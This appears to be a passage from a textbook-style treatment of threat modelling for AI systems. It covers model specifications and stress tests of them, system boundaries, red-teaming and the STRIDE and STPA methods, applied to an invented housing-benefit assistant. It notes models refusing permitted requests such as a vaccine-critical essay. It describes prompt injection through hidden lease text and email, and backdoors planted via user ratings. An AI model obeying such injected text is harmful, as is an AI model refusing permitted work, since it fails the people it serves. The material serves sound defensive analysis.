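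The gap between a proxy and the real goal often grows once people start to optimize the proxy, and AI systems can exploit a proxy in ways nobody intended, so publishing one is risky. Keeping it secret is also a problem, because outsiders need to know what a system was optimizing to judge whether it is biased. A reasonable compromise is to publish the proxy and its known gaps but keep the specific test cases private.

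Using a proxy gives up more than the other two options. A proof settles whether a statement is true, and a listed loss is at least the thing people care about, but a proxy measures something nobody wanted for its own sake.

### Behavior guidelines as partial specifications

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave, and these combine all three approaches. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, works. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users, and each has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, much like a list of losses, so the model should not help a user make a bomb. Defaults apply until someone asks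 for something else, so a user can usually have the model insult him for fun. For gray areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and short worked examples.

OpenAI thinks even a very intelligent model needs more guidance than an instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an objective standard of success, but it does not determine which tradeoffs to make between values. OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters, and it compares the document to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it.

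The Model Spec is therefore a partial specification, and it does not guarantee how models will behave. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, and that the document usually aims for behavior up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it, and no training can cover every situation. The document also describes only the model, whereas users deal with a product that has memory, monitoring and other layers. A threat model for such a product could use the Model Spec to define intended behavior, but would need other evidence to predict how the product will behave.

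### A stress test of the Model Spec

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for cases that such documents leave undecided or give conflicting guidance on. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values compete. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its costs. The team also produced versions in which the user already leans toward one of the values, for a total of over 410,000 scenarios. About 300,000 of these were distinct enough to draw different behavior from models.

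Twelve models responded: five from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, another model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and scored every answer on it. The team measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the scores for each of the two values and using the larger one. At the team's threshold of 1.5, at least two models must be three or more points apart. In over 220,000 scenarios at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in over 70,000 most of the models diverged widely.

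Companies want different things from their models, so disagreement between companies doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's document is flawed. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same Model Spec. Three judging models (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the full April 2025 version of the spec and each answer. An answer failed if the majority verdict was that it broke the rules or that its compliance was ambiguous.

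| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those where the twelve models disagreed widely | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those where the five OpenAI models disagreed widely | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The rise in the middle column is unsurprising, because the more the answers differ, the more likely it is that one of them breaks a rule. When five models give very different answers, at least one would be expected to be acceptable, so Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last column that when all five fail, the document may leave no acceptable answer. The percentages alone don't rule out that these scenarios are simply harder, but individual cases support the team's reading at least some of the time. In one, a request could have served legitimate research or caused harm. Answering it broke the safety rules, and refusing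 it broke the rule that a model should assume the best of its users.

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but whether this violates the Model Spec is more debatable. Zhang and colleagues count it as a violation because the Spec asks models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and includes an example in which the model should help plan a tobacco company without moralizing. But the Spec also asks for factual accuracy, which someone could cite to defend the refusals.

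The judges had similar trouble. Over 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Two judges agreed with each other about 72% of the time on average, which sounds respectable until one asks how often they would agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

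On average the judges flagged 40% of answers and passed 60%. If they had done so at random, two of them would have agreed with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the judges' agreement was less than halfway between the two.

For example, o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about a response to a parent who wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. Everything in the curriculum the model supplied was accurate. o3 found no falsehood in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omission itself a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than to carelessness. People would probably disagree about the curriculum too. A guarantee that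 a model "complies with the Model Spec" would therefore be hard to refute in many of these cases, because informed readers could not agree on whether the model had complied.

Answers that every judge approves can still differ greatly. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested lawful ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing more. The judges passed all the answers, although a frightened person would have found some far more useful.

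The team built the scenarios to provoke conflicts, so these figures do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, and the version of the Model Spec in the test are now out of date. The method is less dated than the results, since a developer can still look for cases in which models trained on the same rules behave differently, and use them to find unclear passages in those rules.

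### The 2026 revision and newer tests

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The guidance now follows five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Harm minimization means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, does and is unsure about. Human agency is people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances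 of everyone affected. OpenAI kept and updated the chain of command, added a section on reading context, and removed much of the detailed style advice.

A document built on values will probably handle unforeseen cases better than a list of rules, but it may be harder to check. Two judges can agree more easily on whether an answer used bullet points than on whether it showed care. Worked examples of hard cases could narrow this difference. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the new examples in the spec, several considerations all support the same answer, so a reader learns little about what to do when they conflict. Mowshowitz otherwise considers the old version solid and the new one close to it in philosophy and practice.

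In March 2026 OpenAI released its own tests, Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports broad improvement across successive models, but acknowledges that older models are at a slight disadvantage because they are judged by more recent rules. These tests can find statements that a model fails to follow, but they are less suited to finding conflicts between statements, which Zhang and colleagues' random pairs were meant to find.

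A newer experiment raises a doubt about any test that forces a model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) used 16 values from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI, though they did not test a specification. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then observed which value each model favored in concrete dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using a correlation, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

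The result depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. When one large Llama model had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could decline to choose in both, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they gave too few definite answers to rank much. Mahajan and colleagues also tried instructing each model with its own stated ranking before the dilemmas, but this did not reliably help, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A score for how well a model follows its values is therefore a proxy too, and reports of it should state which answers the model was allowed to give.

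### Three losses and two proxies for the housing-benefit assistant

The invented city can use all of these methods. It can prove, for instance, that the ordinary software around the language model lets a conversation open or change only the logged-in resident's file. This would hold whatever the model writes, so it would stop the fraudster's hidden instruction from altering other people's records. It would not help a resident whose own file is wrong.

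For the rest, the city writes down three losses, with a statement for each that a tester could check:

| Invented loss | A statement someone can check | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A household goes without benefit it is owed | For one tenant with one lease and one salary, the form shows the amount in the rulebook | The grandmother, the friends who share a lease, and anyone who gives up |
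| A person who threatens an applicant finds out where she lives | The assistant never shows a stored address in the chat | An address that she types herself on a phone he can read |
| A resident who answered honestly has to repay money or faces a fraud charge | Every figure on the form matches an answer that the resident has confirmed | Questions that the assistant should have asked but did not |

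The statements are much narrower than the losses, and an assistant that never completed a form would satisfy all of them. The city therefore also needs to measure whether the assistant is useful. It has two proxies for this, the thumbs-up rating at the end of each conversation and the share of forms that caseworkers accept without correction.

Residents give their ratings before the decision, so the ratings measure little more than whether the conversation was pleasant. Residents who close the window in frustration give no rating.

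The acceptance rate, though it looks more objective, leaves out residents who give up before completing a form. Suppose 1,000 residents start a conversation, 600 complete a form, and caseworkers accept 540 of the forms unchanged, a rate of 90%. The contractor then adds a stern warning about penalties for false statements, and 100 residents with complicated households give up. Now 500 complete a form and caseworkers accept 475. The rate has risen to 95%, but 65 fewer residents have an accepted form. The city can guard against this by always reporting how many people started.

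That would still not reveal a form that is neat, consistent and wrong. A caseworker who sees no grandson on the form has no reason to add one, and a caseworker who has come to trust the assistant may stop checking. To measure how often such errors occur, the city could pay an independent benefits adviser to interview a random sample of applicants and fill in their forms from scratch.

Both proxies also miss the people who left before the end. Combining the two scores would still miss them, so the city would have to contact some of them and ask why they stopped, taking care over who might answer the phone.

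## Setting the system's boundary and operating conditions

Each of the invented city's three losses can happen even when the assistant makes no mistake. For example, a caseworker may misread a correct form. Whether the city's analysts find such cases depends on where they draw the system's boundary, which separates the parts they examine from those they take for granted. If caseworkers are outside the boundary, the analysts won't examine how caseworkers could cause a loss, and the threat model can include them only as an assumption, if someone writes it down.

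An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina. After the flood, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a flood-control system for $14.5 billion. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which a better levee does not repair, had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

### Three possible boundaries

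Analysts can draw an AI system's boundary around the model alone, the product built on it, or the product together with the people and institutions that surround it.

A model-only analysis covers inputs and outputs. It suits questions whose answers don't depend on where the model runs, such as whether it can explain how to make a nerve agent. But it reveals little about how much damage a wrong answer would do. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team, which deliberately tries to make the company's AI systems fail or cause harm. They point out that the same model could help someone write fiction or summarize patients' records. An invented detail that is harmless in a story could kill a patient if it appeared in a medical summary.

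A product also contains ordinary software, such as a website, a document store, filters and connected tools. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could have reached internal parts of the service by uploading a specially made file. No test of the model would have found this flaw, because it was in FFmpeg. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who reconstructed encrypted chatbot answers from the lengths of the word fragments that the service sent, without exploiting any weakness in the model.

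The widest boundary also includes the people who use the product, the people who act on its output, the people it affects, and the rules they all work under.

### What designers miss when they leave people out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists who work on fairness usually draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They blame abstraction, the habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Programmers could hardly build anything large without it, but the researchers see fairness as a property of the court or employer using a program, not of the program alone.

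The paper describes five "abstraction traps" and illustrates them with the risk scores that US courts use before trial. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

Designers fall into the framing trap when they fail to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. A supplier might guarantee that a court using its score thresholds will treat two racial groups almost equally. The guarantee holds only if judges follow the recommendations, which they do inconsistently. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 320 of 1,000 in the other, a gap of two percentage points. The judges release 100 of the 300 anyway, but only 32 of the 320. The court then detains 20% of one group and 28.8% of the other, a gap of 8.8 points, even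 though the tool worked as its supplier intended.

The supplier could still make a truthful promise about the recommendations alone. That promise has some value, since biased scores make it harder for a court to be fair. But a threat model has to make clear that the promise covers recommendations and not detentions.

Scores can also change how people behave. Judges may defer to a number because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company supplied it, and their reactions may change once scores become routine. Defendants may adapt too. The questionnaire behind COMPAS, a risk score, asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and most people can guess which answer is better for them. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee such changes the ripple effect trap. An assumption about people's behavior that is true before launch may therefore no longer hold a year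 later.

The portability trap is the mistake of reusing a tool in a setting with different people and rules. Even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. In an older example, French engineers designed light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity.

In the formalism trap, designers mistake a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept. Journalists at ProPublica called COMPAS unfair because its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. There is no mathematical way to settle which measure matters more, and legality also depends on things that neither measure captures. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome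 is the same.

Designers who start from a technology may also never ask whether anyone should build it, which is the solutionism trap. A state that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release defendants charged with nonviolent crimes by default, without using scores. Widening the boundary around a scoring tool does not bring up this option, because the tool is always inside the boundary. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest asking first whether a technical solution is appropriate and dealing with the framing trap last.

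### Operating conditions

A claim about a system also needs operating conditions, which are the uses and settings in which the claim is supposed to hold. Engineers of automated vehicles call a description of these conditions an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so a manufacturer that has written down its operational design domain claims only that the car is safe within that domain.

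Khlaaf extends the idea to AI in general, replacing roads and weather with five categories. The entries in the last column are invented:

| Category | What it covers | The housing-benefit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The field and the particular use | Applications for housing benefit in one city |
| Users and other people | Users, people whom the data describe, data labelers, human supervisors | Applicants, their households, caseworkers, the contractor's staff |
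| Interfaces and other routes to harm (the "vector") | Training data, the model, the surrounding software, the ways in and out | The chat window, uploaded leases, the ratings used for tuning |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and migration status | Blind residents, recent immigrants |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and staff that the organization must protect | Applicants' records, the benefit budget |

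Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category, even where they expect no risk, and to look at combinations of categories. In one sample entry, a program that detects skin cancer is more likely to miss it in a patient with darker skin. The entry combines a domain (health), a route (training data that underrepresent some groups), and a protected characteristic (race).

The category of users also includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", such as correcting the model, justifying its decisions or being accountable for them. A threat model that relies on human oversight should list which of these roles the person has the time and authority to perform.

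Khlaaf concludes that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without such limits. A risk depends on how likely a hazard is and how severe its effects would be, and both vary with the use. A model that people can use for anything presents too many combinations to examine. Aviation authorities certify a particular design under particular airworthiness rules, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf likewise wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

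This is a convincing objection to calling a model "safe", but it is weaker against narrow claims about the few outputs that are harmful in almost any use, such as sexual images of children. Even the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which criticizes the focus on models, accepts that changing the model appears to help with some of these.

A larger difficulty is that the developer of a general model doesn't control its uses and, as Bloomfield and Rushby noted, often doesn't know them. If it publishes the model's weights, it may never learn who is using them. Deployers, the organizations that put a model to work in a product or service, know more but don't fully control its uses either. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes chatbot users whose conversations ran so long that the model's safety training became less effective. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not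 prevent it. Carmakers have to allow for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a car, whether or not a contract prohibits it. So a threat model should list the operating conditions and state what happens when someone uses the system outside them.

### What developers and deployers should each state

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and the deployer knows where people will use it, so neither can write the whole threat model alone.

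The developer should state the model's version, which uses, languages and tools it has tested, which harms it tries to prevent in every use, and which failures it knows about. It should also explain which safeguards are in the model and which exist only in its own products, because a company that buys access to the model may not get the filters on the developer's own chatbot.

The deployer should describe the particular use, the people who will use the product and the others it affects. The deployer should also list the records and tools the model can access, name who acts on the output, and explain what that person should do when the output looks wrong.

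The deployer then has to compare the two statements and find another way to secure any condition it relies on that the developer does not guarantee. Suppose the invented city's contractor relies on the model to ignore instructions hidden in uploaded leases. The developer is unlikely to guarantee this. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in that input. The contractor should therefore make sure the model never receives another applicant's records, which is the purpose of the city's proof about the surrounding software.

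The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models and deployers of high-risk systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that deployers assess their own uses but not "systemic" risks. That seems sensible, because a single deployer cannot see harms that arise when many companies' products interact.

Deployers can leave important things out of their part. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) examines a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. The study concentrated on the six of the tender's 17 documents that dealt with system requirements. The tender covered security and privacy in detail, down to the reporting of data breaches. But it set no measure or minimum standard for the quality of the matches, included no complaints procedure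 for jobseekers, and did not mention anti-discrimination law. Caseworkers could give the supplier feedback on the matches, but the tender left unclear whether they would be able to see why the system had made them.

UWV may already have a complaints procedure, and it has to obey the law whatever the tender contains. Nobody had built the system yet, so the study cannot show that the omissions harmed anyone. But a supplier could apparently have met the requirements with a system that worked much worse for women than for men, without anyone having to check. de Troya and colleagues also describe how one omission can hide another. Caseworkers who cannot interpret the matches may stop giving feedback, and developers may take their silence to mean that the system works well.

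De Troya and colleagues stress that drawing a boundary is also an exercise of power. Whoever writes the tender decides which problems the supplier has to consider, while jobseekers live with the result.

### Microsoft's threat categories

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The products were very different, so the team needed a common way to describe what it found. It drew five categories from this experience: the system under test, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that makes the failure possible, and the impact.

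For example, the system might be an assistant that summarizes a person's email. The actor is a scammer who uses prompt injection to make the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models have trouble distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. If the person clicks the link, the impact may be stolen data.

The actor can be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. The team has played users who had lost a loved one or talked of harming themselves, to see whether a chatbot's replies could make things worse. In another operation, it asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving either a gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and recorded the genders by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than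 when an attacker provokes it, yet most research assumes an attacker.

These categories still reflect their origin in security. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" among the tactics, although someone in mourning isn't trying to evade anything. A more serious limitation is that the "system" is the model or application under test, so the scheme has a place for the user but no separate place for an office that acts on the output, or for the rules that office follows.

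### Organizations and working conditions

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most red-teaming of AI looks for flaws in models and neglects the larger system. They see red-teaming as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and think it should start before anyone builds anything. They propose doing it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A red team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement what happens to the people and other systems that have come to depend on the retired system.

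The criticism is only partly fair to Microsoft's team, which found the FFmpeg flaw because it tests whole products. But the team mostly examines existing products, and its reports contain little about the organizations that will use those products.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), also written by people at Microsoft, focuses more on the people who do the testing. Red-teamers have to decide what counts as harmful, often with little guidance beyond their own experience. Social media companies that first relied on their own employees to judge posts often underestimated the harms that women and ethnic minorities faced. The work can also hurt red-teamers, who may have to think like a sex trafficker and then read the model's replies. Companies send some of this work to outside vendors, whose workers often have less protection, and confidentiality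 agreements can keep employees from raising concerns in public.

Gillespie and colleagues present no new data in their essay, and they acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied the psychological effects of red-teaming. Even so, the people who do this work belong inside the widest boundary because the system affects them. One of Khlaaf's sample hazards is the distress of a data labeler who has to read hateful material. Working conditions also affect the quality of the evidence. If a tester is exhausted or is not allowed to report a problem, the developer may mistake the missing result for a good one.

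### How far to widen the boundary

An analyst could keep widening the boundary to include even the housing market and the next election, but Selbst and colleagues warn that including everyone and everything would remove the benefits of abstraction. They add that when too little is known about a social setting, an approximate model is as likely to make things worse as better. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal requires cooperation across departments, standard ways to report flaws, and tools that developers have not yet created. A wider boundary also includes more human behavior, which nobody can guarantee.

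Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts of the system the fairness claim covers. They leave open which social element to choose. A reasonable rule is to include any person or office whose ordinary behavior could turn a correct output into one of the listed losses, and to write down the most important things left outside the boundary. A team can also analyze parts of the system that its guarantees don't cover. For example, the invented city's contractor can study how caseworkers read its forms without promising anything about caseworkers.

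### The boundary of the housing-benefit assistant

The invented city compares three boundaries:

| Boundary | What is inside | A harm that first becomes visible here |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers | The model misstates a rule about savings |
| The product | Also the rulebook, uploaded documents, residents' files and the form | The assistant uses last year's rulebook |
| The product with people and institutions | Also applicants, their households, caseworkers, the appeals office and the contractor's staff | Correct forms wait so long that tenants fall behind on their rent |

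The city chooses the widest of the three boundaries. It leaves out landlords and the national law that sets benefit levels, but records an assumption that most landlords will wait a month for late rent. Its operating conditions cover adults who apply for themselves, in the two languages the contractor has tested. Anyone else gets a caseworker's phone number.

The long wait in the last row can happen without anyone making an error. Before the launch, residents sent in 900 applications a month, and the caseworkers could decide 1,000. The assistant makes applying so much easier that 1,100 now arrive each month. The backlog grows by 100 a month, so after a year 1,200 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits about five weeks before a caseworker opens her form. Most landlords will not wait that long, and some start eviction proceedings.

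Households are still going without money they are owed, even though the model's answers and the product's completed forms have all been correct. The city's three checkable statements all hold, and caseworkers accept nearly every form without correction. The problem is visible only when someone compares the number of forms that arrive with the number of decisions, and only the housing office has both figures.

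The contractor cannot promise to hire more caseworkers, but the city can. The city adds a condition to the threat model requiring caseworkers to decide at least as many applications as arrive each month, and it names the official who has to act if they fall behind.

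## Finding what can go wrong

The invented city discovered its backlog because someone happened to compare two figures. A threat model should depend less on luck, and engineers have procedures for asking what could go wrong with each piece of a system. STRIDE starts with kinds of attack, asset-centered analysis with the things an attacker might want to read or change, and STPA with the losses to be prevented.

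They are easiest to compare on one small part of the housing-benefit assistant. A resident uploads her lease. The assistant reads the rent and the tenants' names from it, asks her for anything else it needs and fills in the form. Once she confirms the form, the assistant stores it in her file with the lease and sends it to a caseworker.

### STRIDE

STRIDE comes from Microsoft, and its name is an acronym of six kinds of attack. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, describe four steps:

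1. Analysts draw a data flow diagram, which contains people and outside systems, running programs, stores of data, and the flows of data between them. They also write down their security assumptions, which later let them exclude some threats.
2. They look up which kinds of attack apply to each element. All six apply to a program, two to a person, and three to a store or a flow.
3. For each combination of element and attack, they go through a published checklist of more specific threats and decide which ones apply.
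4. They document the threats, often as short descriptions of how someone would misuse the system.

The diagram for the lease has two people (the resident and the caseworker), one program (the assistant), one store (the resident's file) and four flows. Data flow between the resident and the assistant in both directions, from the assistant to the file, and from the assistant to the caseworker. That makes 2 × 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 × 3 = 25 combinations to check, which might produce threats like these:

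| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or program | A former partner logs in with an old password |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | A landlord hides text in the lease that makes the assistant enter a higher rent |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | A resident denies having confirmed the form, and the city has no record |
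| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | The former partner opens the stored lease and reads the new address |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Someone floods the website with huge files on the night of a deadline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for others | Hidden text in a lease makes the assistant mark the form as already checked |

Two of these reveal gaps in the city's plans. The city wanted the assistant never to show a stored address in the chat, but a former partner who can open the lease can read the address in it. The missing record could also hurt an honest resident, who couldn't prove what she confirmed if the city accused her of fraud.

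None of the 25 combinations would prompt an analyst to consider the grandson who stays from Thursday to Sunday. His grandmother's lease names only her, so the assistant enters a household of one. She confirms it because she doesn't know that he might count as a member of the household. Nobody has impersonated anyone or changed any data, so an analyst who follows the checklist has no reason to examine the entry.

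STRIDE also relies on requirements that someone else has to supply. Analysts can recognize tampering only if they know who may change what, and improper disclosure only if they know who may see what. If the city has never decided whether a caseworker may read the whole chat, analysts using STRIDE can't tell whether doing so is a breach.

### Asset-centered analysis

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) propose that analysts examine a product once and reuse the result whenever a new attack appears. They divide an AI system into eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring the model, the results of doing so, and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

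For each asset, analysts ask which of nine things an attacker could do to it. The attacker might read all of the asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or observe when the system uses it. He might also change it freely, change it within limits, influence it indirectly, add to it without being able to read it, or make it unavailable. Analysts then compare the attacker's capabilities with a list of known attacks, each described by the minimum capabilities it requires, and keep the attacks that are possible.

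A landlord who supplies the lease can write anything in it. The lease is only part of the language model's input, and he can't read the rest, but being able to add text is enough for prompt injection.

When analysts use this method to ask where the model's training data came from, they also find the thumbs-up ratings, which the lease diagram left out. Anyone with an account can add to these ratings. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through the example of a backdoor, in which an attacker slips examples with a hidden trigger into the training data and later uses the trigger to get the output he wants. He needs to be able to add to the training data and make limited changes to later inputs. A resident of the invented city can do both, so the analysts have to list a backdoor as possible, though they don't yet know whether a few hundred ratings would be enough to create one.

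City analysts can't inspect how the original developer trained the model. Under the method, they state what they assume attackers could have done earlier to components from elsewhere, and they justify that assumption, for instance by citing the supplier's reputation or records of where the data came from.

The method assumes an adversary throughout. Honest residents who dislike awkward questions also influence the assistant through their ratings. Analysts who examine the ratings may notice this, but no step of the method requires them to.

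Choosing the most important asset first can also hide a loss. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a law firm that is considering using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm makes the confidentiality of customer data its main goal and gives less weight to errors in the letters because an advisor will check each one. The paper's tool, ThreatFinderAI, finds ten assets in the design but displays only four under this goal. These priorities are defensible if the advisor checks carefully, but if he starts signing letters without reading them, the firm will not have analyzed the errors he misses.

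### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a model of the process, meaning its beliefs about the current situation. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because the controller may act on a false belief.

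Analysts first list the losses and hazards. Next they draw the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. They then look for four kinds of unsafe control action, in which the controller fails to take a necessary action, takes a harmful one, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen.

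For the lease, one loss is that a household goes without benefit it is owed, and the corresponding hazard is a form that doesn't match the household's circumstances. One of the assistant's control actions is to ask about the home and who lives there. It can be unsafe in all four ways:

| How the action is unsafe | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The assistant copies the names from the lease and never asks about the grandson |
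| Taken | It asks a woman for her new address while her violent former partner can read her phone |
| Wrong time or order | It asks after she has confirmed the form, so her answer never reaches the caseworker |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It asks for one document after another until she gives up |

No row involves a technical attack, and the first and last need no attacker. Analysts then consider why the assistant might not ask about the grandson. It may treat the lease as a complete list of the household. It may lack feedback, because successful appeals never reach the contractor. The question may not appear on an old phone, or the grandmother may misunderstand it and answer "just me". Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only the first is about the model's behavior.

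Google's reliability engineers use STPA on ordinary software. In an article that USENIX published in December 2024, they describe a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its quota. Reducing the quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. People had paid much attention to the rule for adjusting quotas, but they understood less well how the program got its figures for each service's usage. In 2021, it received a figure that was too low for an important service and, working as designed, calculated a quota that was far too small. The system waited several weeks before making the change, to give people time to object, but nobody had arranged to notify them, and the change caused a significant outage.

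Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says that most software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend little or no time on the feedback path. A data flow diagram doesn't help much to find this problem, because its arrows don't distinguish commands from feedback. Holthaus gives an example in which a control diagram with just four boxes immediately showed that a controller didn't have enough information to make its decisions.

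### STPA when nobody agrees what is safe

People disagree more about many harms from AI than about whether an airplane crash is a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and a set of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The losses for the first two included death or injury. The losses for the image generators were more debatable and included loss of creativity and diversity, which are much harder to recognize when they occur.

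The four questions about control actions needed little change, but other steps needed more. Rismani and colleagues found that a component's place in the control diagram can depend on workplace rules. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the program is in effect the controller. The assistant in the invented city could become the controller in the same way if a caseworker had to justify in writing every change to its form. The team also added a kind of cause that STPA users don't usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the AI can do before anyone has adjusted the safeguards.

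The city can't use STPA to decide whether the grandson counts toward the household size. But the analysts can agree that, either way, it is unsafe for the assistant to enter a household size without mentioning that the rules don't settle the case. They can then set the constraint that the assistant must pass such cases to a caseworker with a note. A tester can check this for every kind of undecided case the city has listed, but not for kinds it hasn't thought of.

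STPA also has gaps, since its four questions did not lead to the missing record of what a resident confirmed or to the backdoor in the ratings. In principle a safety analysis can include attacks, as Khlaaf proposes, because "the landlord hid text in the lease" could explain why the assistant entered the wrong rent. But someone has to know that landlords can do this, and a list of attacks is a good way to find out. For the housing-benefit assistant, it therefore makes sense to start with STPA and then use STRIDE and the asset list wherever an attacker could cause an unsafe action.

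### How many threats do analysts find?

The best-studied of these procedures is STRIDE. Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers, and two experts judged their reports. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and overlooked 38.7. The study measured two ratios for each team:

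precision = correct threats / (correct threats + incorrect threats)

recall = correct threats / (correct threats + overlooked threats)

Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36, so about a fifth of the reported threats were wrong, and the teams missed nearly two-thirds of the threats they could have found. They found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent documenting them. In the third year, four teams analyzed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76, their recall was 0.31, and their rate was only 0.5 correct threats an hour.

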